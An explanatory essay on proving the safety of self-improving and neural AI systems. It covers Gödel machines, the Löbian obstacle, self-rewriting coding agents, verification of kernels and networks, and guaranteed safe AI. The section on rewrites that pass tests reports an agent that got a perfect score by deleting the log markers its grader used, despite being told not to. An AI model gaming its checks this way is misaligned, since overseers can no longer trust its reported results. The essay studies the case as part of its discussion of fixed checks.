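### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with a program that interacts with its environment, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and its utility function. The utility function is a formula that defines success, for example as the expected total reward over the rest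 of the machine's life.

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite at a given time leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The machine can do this without calculating its utility. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, it might only have to show that the time saved over the machine's lifetime is worth more than the time the rewrite takes.

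If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that it is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. That optimality is relative to the machine's axioms and its initial proof searcher. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but strictly they must be sound, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

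Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. One reason is the proof search, which tries short proof-generating programs first and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If these programs are written with a set of 10 instructions and the first one that works is 20 instructions long, the search may take about 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's result that the search has the best possible order of complexity holds only up to constant factors like this one.

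Language models now find proofs far more efficiently, so proof search is less of a problem than it was in 2003. The axioms are harder to supply. Proving that a change to a coding assistant will make it more useful would require a mathematical account of its users and their projects. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Most of the improvements developers make to AI systems today probably fall into this category.

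### The Löbian obstacle

The machine has trouble approving a successor that works the way it does, even with good axioms and a fast search. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They called agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, because each one is followed by another of the same kind, like tiles in a row.

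*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simple agent to explain the problem. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted program, which today could be a language model, suggests another action, with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. If the proof passes a checker, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

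Anyone who trusts the agent's logic, T, can see that it never does worse than the default. Either it takes the default or T proves that its action is at least as good, and what T proves is true. Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, also using T, with a better source of suggestions. The agent would like to reason the same way:

1. From the successor's code, T proves that if the successor takes an action b other than the default, then T proves "b is at least as good as the default".
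2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove in T that b really is at least as good.
3. That requires the principle "if T proves that b is at least as good as the default, then it is", for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for an action only if it already proves that the action is at least as good as the default.

The agent could therefore approve the successor this way only if it could prove that every available action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst choice. It can't even approve an exact copy of itself by this argument.

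A successor that only proved theorems would be less of a problem because, as Weaver points out, the agent could ask for each proof and check it line by line. But an agent that delegates actions has to approve judgements that the successor hasn't made yet. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that the agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, since it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms.

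Fallenstein and Soares found a further difficulty for Gödel machines, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving the code alone before they make it. If the machine's logic were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, so it might prove that the best possible rewrite is justified and then make it. The machine cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't rule this out and therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving the code alone.

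Some simple cases seem to avoid this second difficulty. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase. Pressing the lever immediately earns more than the unchanged machine could earn later, however lucky it was.

### A button that nobody presses

One could add an axiom stating that everything the expanded logic proves is true, so that each version trusts any later version with the same logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the expanded logic would be inconsistent. In the procrastination paradox, an agent using such a logic never does a task because it can always prove that a later version will do it.

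Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code. The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so it concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

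An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't infer that the button will be pressed from the fact that its later self will have proved it. It therefore presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox. A way around the obstacle is inadequate if it lets the agent put off pressing the button forever.

### Changing the logic with each generation

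The simplest way to avoid this problem is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, so the agent and its successors might put off pressing the button, but at most seven times.

After seven rewrites, however, the agent has only ZFC left and can't approve another rewrite in this way. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every descending sequence of levels ends. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, even though the rewrites are supposed to be improvements.

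Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless chain of logics, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each logic trusts the next, meaning that it accepts whatever the next one proves. The plain form of this chain fails because the logics differ only in their numbers. Any proof in T₀ could be turned, within T₀, into a proof in T₁ by adding one to the number of every logic it mentions. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it would then trust itself, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

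They therefore let each Tₙ trust the next logic only if n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in a stronger system, such as ZF. Each logic can check this for its own n by a finite calculation. But to raise the numbers in every possible proof, T₀ would need to prove that no n is such a code number, which would mean proving ZF consistent, and T₀ can't do that.

The drawback is that T₀ wrongly concludes that ZF is inconsistent, because it can prove that it would contradict itself if ZF were consistent. Yudkowsky showed in a short note the same year that the chain also fails the button test, because each version trusts whatever the next one proves and so can leave pressing the button to the next.

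Benja Fallenstein found an infinite chain of logics that prove only true statements. Each logic can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems of the form "at every time t, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check the claim for any particular t. This could cover "the AI never destroys the world" but not "somebody eventually presses the button", so an agent can't use it to justify leaving the button for a successor to press.

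Fallenstein and Soares consider this approach more promising. They show that an agent can use it to justify endless rewrites if its goal is a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less, and a computer can calculate the quantities involved. But the agent can no longer trust its successor about goals with no deadline.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses the same logic throughout and adds a number k whose value the agent doesn't know. If k is above 0, whatever the logic proves about k is true of k − 1. The agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next k steps.

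Suppose a successor takes over one step from now and proves that its own action is safe for k steps. The agent can infer only that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. But because the successor starts one step later, k − 1 steps are enough to reach the end of the k steps that the agent cares about.

The logic is consistent, since its new axioms are trivially true if k is 0, and an argument by induction extends this to every larger number. People outside the system can therefore think of k as large as they like, but the agent can't prove that k is at least 1, so it could never prove that its successor is safe for a million steps. If the agent has to prove that the button will be pressed within k steps, it has to press it now, because k might be 0. But k doesn't correspond to anything in the world, so it is unclear what the agent believes when it believes that an action is safe for k steps.

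### Weaver's chain of agents

Weaver's notion of an assertible statement lets a machine act on a theorem it knows to be provable without having the proof. Approving another agent's future actions takes more. Weaver imagines a chain of agents M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, with numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one greater than the next. An agent may act if it can prove that its action would make it assertible, κ times over, that the goal is achieved. (A statement is assertible twice over if it is assertible that it is assertible.)

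M₁ can approve M₂ because M₂'s standard has one fewer level than M₁'s. M₁ can infer that a statement is assertible from the fact that M₂ has proved it, and this inference adds the missing level. All the agents use the same logic.

Ordinary whole numbers can't keep falling by one forever, so the κs are not ordinary numbers. They cause no contradiction, because any proof of one would use only finitely many of the κs, and ordinary numbers could replace those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He admits that this is a non-standard solution and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard one.

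The agents also never prove that they will achieve the goal, only that this is assertible many times over. Weaver's rule also seems to fail the button test. If activating the next agent counts as an action, M₁ can activate M₂, which can activate M₃, and so on, with every agent following the rule and none pressing the button.

### Giving up some self-knowledge

One of the three conditions behind Löb's theorem, when applied to knowledge, is that an agent who knows P also knows that it knows P. Ahrenbach drops this condition for both knowledge and belief in two "Löb-safe" logics. In one, an agent believes P only if it doesn't believe that it doesn't know P. The other requires only that the agent doesn't know that it doesn't know P. In both, whatever an agent knows is true.

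An agent that acts on formal proofs can't easily avoid the problem this way, because if it has a proof, it can check the proof and so prove that the proof exists. These logics may describe a cautious person better than a machine with a proof checker.

They also have a problem that has nothing to do with Löb's condition. The logician Richard Montague showed in 1963 that self-reference leads to a contradiction in any logic where whatever an agent knows is true and the agent knows everything the logic proves. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D":

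1. If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know D. So the agent does not know D.
2. That is exactly what D states, so the logic has proved D.
3. The agent knows everything the logic proves, so it knows D, which contradicts the first step.

Both of Ahrenbach's logics have these two rules and are meant for agents who can form self-referential sentences. Besides blocking Löb's argument, the logics would therefore have to restrict such sentences or give up one of the rules.

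### Probabilities and revisable estimates

An agent might settle for high confidence in its successor instead of proof. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as proof-based systems.

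Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, also gives probabilities to mathematical statements, and it improves them as it computes for longer. The algorithm works like a market in which every efficiently computable trading strategy can bet on whether statements are true. Its probabilities are the market prices, which it sets so that no strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

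One result is a form of self-trust. Given that a later version of itself will assign a statement a probability above 90%, the algorithm assigns it roughly 90% or more. It also comes to assign a probability close to 100% to the claim that its axioms don't lead to a contradiction within any given number of symbols, even if it could never check all the proofs of that length. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm doesn't have to prove that its later self is right.

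These guarantees hold only in the long run, so the algorithm may still be badly wrong at any particular time. It is also far too slow to use. Finally, the guarantees are about what a later version will believe, but an agent that builds a successor has to know what the successor will do.

A later proposal concerns estimates that a new argument can overturn. Suppose two safety checks each miss 1 in 1,000 bad programs. With no reason to think the misses are related, one would estimate that 1 in a million bad programs gets past both. If somebody points out that both checks tend to fail on very long programs, the estimate should go up.

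In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to formalize this kind of reasoning. They listed properties that a good method for making such estimates should have, but knew of no method that had them all. An agent could use such a method to estimate how often a successor would go wrong when it cannot find a proof. But the agent would need protection against selective arguments, because mentioning only the considerations that lower the estimate could make almost any successor look safe.

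### Does the agent have to trust its successor?

Critics of this research doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. Suppose the email assistant that must never write to an address outside an approved list sends all its mail through a short filter. An agent that redesigns the assistant can prove in the ordinary way that the new version still sends everything through the filter. The proof doesn't depend on how the new version reasons, just as the seL4 proofs hold whatever the applications do. The agent also chooses the new design, so it can pick one that is easy to verify.

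The same approach can work when every action needs a proof. If the proof checker is outside the agent and no version of the agent can alter it, no version has to prove that the checker's logic is sound. Only the people who installed the checker need to believe that, and they can have good reasons that can't be proved within the logic itself. Weaver similarly suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

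Defenders of the research reply that people would then be stuck with the first checker and the first specification. This is only partly true of the checker, since Milawa, for example, can replace its own checker with a faster one. It can't adopt a stronger logic this way, but few programs need one.

The specification is the more serious problem. A filter for email addresses is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of harming people. A fixed definition written today would probably contain mistakes, and a more capable successor might be better able to find them. But the agent would have to trust the successor's judgement to let it correct the definition.

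The defenders also argue that an agent can't check every future successor in detail. It may be able to verify its immediate successor, but it could hardly understand the millionth, which a much smarter machine would have designed. It therefore needs a general argument, for example that each version builds only safe successors.

This argument is sound for some properties. If every version must keep the filter and pass on the same requirement, the filter is an invariant, and ordinary induction shows that the millionth version will still have it. Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the only reason to think a version safe is that it will prove its own actions safe. It therefore matters most for agents that have to revise their own standards, and much less for those that people keep behind a fixed check.

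MIRI once gave this problem a prominent place, and Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* listed reasoning about smarter successors as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. Outside reviewers were less sure that it would be useful. One, whose comments appear in a document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it hard to predict how far MIRI's methods for self-trust in HOL could go in practice. In the response, this point was accepted, and slow follow-up work was attributed to rough edges in HOL.

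By late 2024, very few people were still working on tiling agents. Interest had moved from logic to probability, and from proving each action safe to proving that a whole system keeps certain properties under stated assumptions. A limited result of this kind exists for agents based on logical induction. Arguments like Löb's still seem promising for cooperation between agents, but the field is far from producing useful advice for people who build AI systems.

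### Rewrites that pass tests

Meanwhile, other researchers have built systems that rewrite themselves without proving anything. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which is a language model with a harness written in Python, and improves them as follows:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
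2. That agent studies records of its failed tasks, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and gets a score.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents helps because some of them lead to better ones later. It also makes mistakes easier to recover from, since the older versions are still there. A Gödel machine may delete its old version when it rewrites itself, so the rewrite has to be right the first time.

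The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Current models score far higher, but the gain is still interesting because it came entirely from edits to the harness, not the language model. These edits included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one.

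Tests can also reward the wrong change. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. Markers in the agents' logs helped a scoring program detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Requiring a proof that the scoring program still received complete logs would have exposed this, and the proof would have been about ordinary code.

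A high score doesn't guarantee good descendants either. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, published later in 2025 by a group that includes Schmidhuber, rates each agent by its descendants' scores as well as its own. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the search took less than half the processor time. Two tasks is a small difference, so the time saving is the stronger result. This approach is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also evaluates a rewrite by everything that follows from it, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates this from samples.

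In both systems, people wrote the procedure that agents use to look for improvements. Zhang and other colleagues made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents* (2026), so their agents can change how they improve themselves as well as how they do their tasks. The tests that score new agents and the rule that picks which agent to modify next mostly stayed outside the agents' control. Like the email filter, they are a fixed check that every successor must pass, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But passing the check shows only that an agent did well on the tested tasks.

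## What an AI built on a neural network can prove about its own implementation

A language model's answer depends on much more than its weights. When someone types a question, the harness assembles a prompt, serving code schedules the request, and small programs called GPU kernels do the arithmetic on graphics processors. Compilers translated this software into machine instructions, and training code produced the weights. A proof about one part does not cover the others, and each needs its own specification:

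| Part | A statement one could try to prove |
|---|---|
| Harness | It never runs a command that the user has not approved |
| Serving code | Text from one user's conversation never enters another's |
| GPU kernels | Each one computes the same function as a simple reference program |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source program does |
| Hardware | The division circuit is right for every pair of inputs |
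| Training code | Training on 1,000 chips gives the same updates as training on one |
| Weights | Small changes to a given image never change its label |

The last row is about the neural network, and the others are about ordinary programs or circuits. None of the statements is a claim that everything the AI proves is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the AI from proving them.

### The Claude Agent SDK

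Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used only a couple of short prompts to get Opus 5.5 to formalise the Agent SDK. The model used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. Some of the 16 sets of fixes were for race conditions, bugs that appear only when operations happen in an unlucky order.

Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that a run like this does not show that the code is correct. The SDK can call functions that its users supply. A Lean version might leave out the case where such a function calls the SDK again before it finishes. If that can happen in the real code, a valid proof about the Lean version could miss a bug in the SDK.

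Models make mistakes of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description of Raft from the original paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

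A translator with fixed rules would be safer, since anyone who finds a mistake in a rule can correct it for every program. An easier check is to run the original code and the formal version on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can't prove that the two are equivalent, but it would probably have exposed the Etcd mistake.

### GPU kernels

A few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, account for nearly all of a language model's computation. Programmers and AI agents keep rewriting the kernels for these operations to make them faster. They usually test a new kernel by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted version on random inputs. They accept small differences because rounding makes even correct kernels produce slightly different results.

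*Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a bug that such tests miss. A kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v, it should have computed 1/r² − ε, but it computed 1/r² + ε. The result is too large by 2ε, which for typical inputs changes the output by less than the tests allow.

Racer runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output is a formula. If one kernel gives (x + y)² and the other gives x² + 2xy + y², a computer algebra program subtracts one from the other and gets 0, which proves the formulas are equal for all x and y. Among 2,408 production kernels, Racer found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. One bug made every "head" of an attention layer produce the same output, when each should compute something different. Vu and Tan estimate that even ideal testing could have detected only 47 of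 the 82.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the first checker of this kind, Volta, which detects 9 of the 82. Users of both tools must trust the program that compares the formulas. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents instead produce proofs, which Lean can check, that a kernel computes the same function as a reference written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

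The agents verified nine of ten kernels adapted from popular open-source projects, using 62.5 million to 529 million input tokens for each. LARK rejected the tenth because one thread can read a memory cell while another is writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so its output is still correct, but LARK forbids all such overlaps. Zhang and colleagues also had to alter nine of the ten kernels in ways that could affect results, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems are about the altered versions, and they don't rule out writes outside the real program's allocated memory.

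Racer and LARK also assume exact arithmetic, while GPUs round. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, had models prove equivalence for 32-bit floating-point numbers. One kernel had to replace negative numbers with zero, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the equivalent of "if y < 0, return 0, otherwise return y". This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic also has a "negative zero", which doesn't count as less than zero. The kernel returned it unchanged, while the reference returned ordinary zero. The proof failed, and the model corrected the kernel.

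Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 kernels in the experiment, and 22 of them also passed a separate check for memory errors and races. The equivalence proofs cover a version of each kernel that runs one step at a time, and they assume that functions such as the exponential behave identically in the kernel and the reference.

A language model scores every possible next token, and when the two highest scores are nearly equal, rounding may change which token ranks first. Even if every kernel were correct in exact arithmetic, that would therefore not be enough to determine the model's output.

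### Compilers, chips and training

Verified compilers such as CompCert and CakeML handle general-purpose languages. A compiler for neural networks also rearranges whole calculations, for example by merging two operations into one, and Vu and Tan cite a tool, TensorRight, that certifies such changes. LARK can work with PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that Nvidia documents publicly, but Nvidia's software must then convert PTX into the instructions that the chip runs, which leaves a gap in verification.

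Chip designers prove some circuits correct, such as those for division, but rely heavily on simulation to check larger designs. A proof about a kernel also needs an accurate description of each GPU instruction. The LARK team checked its descriptions by running real GPUs on random inputs, so its proofs still depend partly on testing.

For training code, Vu and Tan mention TrainVerify, which checks that a training program spread over many devices matches its single-device version. This is useful because a small systematic error, such as the wrong variance above, can build up over millions of training steps. But correct training code can still produce a badly behaved model, for example when the model can earn its reward by exploiting weak specifications.

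The serving code outside the kernels is ordinary concurrent software. Proving that it keeps users' conversations separate would resemble proving that an operating system keeps applications out of each other's memory.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

The property most commonly proved about a network's weights is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels of x by at most ε, where ε is a small fixed number. The label doesn't have to be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere.

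Interval bound propagation is a simple way to prove local robustness. It starts with the range of each input and works out a range for each neuron in turn. This network has two inputs and two neurons:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The label is "yes" if y is above 0. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y is 2 and the label is "yes". These are the ranges for two values of ε:

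| Quantity | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₁ | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.8 to 0.8 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 1.2 |
| y | 0.4 to 2.8 | −0.4 to 3.2 |

For ε = 0.4, y is always above 0, so the network is robust. For ε = 0.6, the method can't prove robustness because its range for y includes negative numbers. The lower limit of −0.4 comes from subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁. But h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 1.6, so no input gives both.

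The network is in fact robust for ε = 0.6, and splitting the problem into two cases proves it. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ > x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.8.

The leading verifiers combine both ideas. They pass formulas from neuron to neuron instead of plain ranges, which loses less information, and split into cases when the result is still too loose. Each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could give about 10^15. Good bounds usually let the verifier skip most of these cases. One benchmark turns 3-SAT problems into networks, so a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on 3-SAT.

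### How large a network

Neural network verification has an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly running Opus 4.8.

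| Networks | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two other image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, while the transformer problems allow a small change to every pixel. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could handle. Still, transformers, including language models, are harder to verify for their size because they contain more complicated operations than the neurons described above.

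Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. No competitor showed any of these answers to be wrong. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also had 10 answers on other benchmarks marked incorrect.

A proof assistant could check a neural network verifier's result, but most verifiers produce no proof that a separate checker could read. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs eventually. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so a network running on real hardware could behave differently from what they verified when an input is very close to the boundary between two labels.

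CWM, the 32-billion-parameter language model described earlier, has more than 200 times as many parameters as even VGG16. Local robustness also suits language poorly, because rewording a question is not a small numerical change. One benchmark tries to deal with this for networks that recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A small network then had to give the right label everywhere in the box.

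α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But even a proved box may leave out a rewording that nobody generated, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Proofs based on how a network works

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this is slow. Even the task of finding the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 17 million possible inputs. An explanation of how the network does the task might give a shorter proof.

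*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves accuracy guarantees for very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Its programs take a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Better explanations led to shorter proofs, and the tightness of the guarantee measured how faithful the explanation was.

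The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the differences have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose the explanation leaves 100 errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to less than 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total as large as 1. In a larger network, the worst-case total soon becomes too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

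Gross and colleagues suggested settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of the worst case, much like the revisable estimates that Christiano, Neyman and Xu tried to formalise. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) extended the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it mainly for judging how accurate and simple an explanation is, which is a more modest use than proving facts about deployed models.

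### Why a large model is harder

A model such as CWM performs about 64 billion operations to produce a single token, or about two per weight. Nobody could check every prompt one at a time, so a useful proof would have to rely on some regularity in the weights, as the proof about the summation loop relied on the loop's invariant. Nobody knows whether large models have regularities strong enough for such a proof.

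Even if proof length were no obstacle, someone would still have to state the theorem. "The model never outputs this password" is easy to state, but a simple filter on the output can guarantee it without any proof about the weights. Stating "the model's answers are honest" as a theorem would require a mathematical account of what the model believes and of what any English sentence means. One could train a second network to judge honesty and try to prove that it would classify every answer the model gives as honest. That claim can be stated formally, but proving it wouldn't establish that the answers are honest, because the second network may be wrong.

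An AI's weights determine exactly what it computes, but they don't specify what it should compute, so access to them doesn't give the AI a standard to prove its behavior against. A proof that a model computes what its weights determine would be equally possible for an honest model and a dishonest one.

The weights presumably encode some notion of honesty, since models can discuss the idea and judge examples of it. If researchers could extract that notion, it might be a helpful starting point for a specification. But it would be the model's own version, including any mistakes it picked up in training, so people would have to check it like any other specification that a model writes for itself. An outsider with a copy of the weights could do the same work, and researchers would have to prove any resulting theorem again after the next round of training.

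### Basing AI safety on proof

Some researchers nevertheless want proof to be the foundation of AI safety. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to control very powerful AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes one way to avoid having to prove things about a network's weights. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. The team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

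People could run the extracted program and discard the network. This works well for addition, which has an obvious specification. It is much less clear whether a short program could replace a network that writes essays, or what one would prove about it. Tegmark also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them.

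In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks proofs that an AI's actions will lead to acceptable outcomes in that model. A proof may establish a probability instead of certainty. Dalrymple launched a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, to build a "gatekeeper" along these lines that would reduce the risks from other AI agents. It aimed for guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

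A gatekeeper can check each action an AI proposes without proving anything about the AI's weights. The hard part is modeling the world. Critics object that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply them.

A benchmark from the 2026 competition is a small example of the problem. The task is to determine whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. To make this easier to verify, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, but its guarantees apply to the imitation, and a real drone may behave differently.

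People are much harder to model than drones. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving a substance harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't even know what much of our RNA does. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to produce verified software but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety, partly because an AI limited to such tasks could not compete with a general one.

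Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every model of a set of axioms. A machine can be safe in the actual world without being safe in every model of our axioms, so some defenders misuse the theorem when they argue from it that any safe system must have a proof of its safety.

A better reply is that a proof does not need a complete model. An engineer could prove that a drone stays within its area as long as the wind is below a stated speed and the motors deliver at least a stated force. Both conditions can be measured, and the drone can land if either fails. Defenders also point out that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that better AI should make both modelling and proof easier. These replies are convincing for machines with well-understood physics, but much weaker for an AI that gives advice to millions of people, because its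 effects depend on what those people do.

ARIA's programme has since changed direction. In its revised thesis, published in May, Ammann (2026) observes that AI agents can produce more code in an hour than a team of people once produced in months, while methods for checking it have not kept up. The programme now aims to use AI to make mathematical modelling and formal verification much faster and more widely usable. Vilkinsons (2026), who heads a participating company, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had set aside money to fine-tune frontier models to work well with verification, but reallocated it because the latest models no longer need the fine-tuning.

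ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page states the core mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit for AI assurance. According to Ammann's profile at MATS, a research training programme, the roughly £60 million programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, microelectronics and control systems. Software and chips can have exact specifications, and engineers already have good physical models for many control systems, so the critics' strongest objection largely doesn't apply to these goals.
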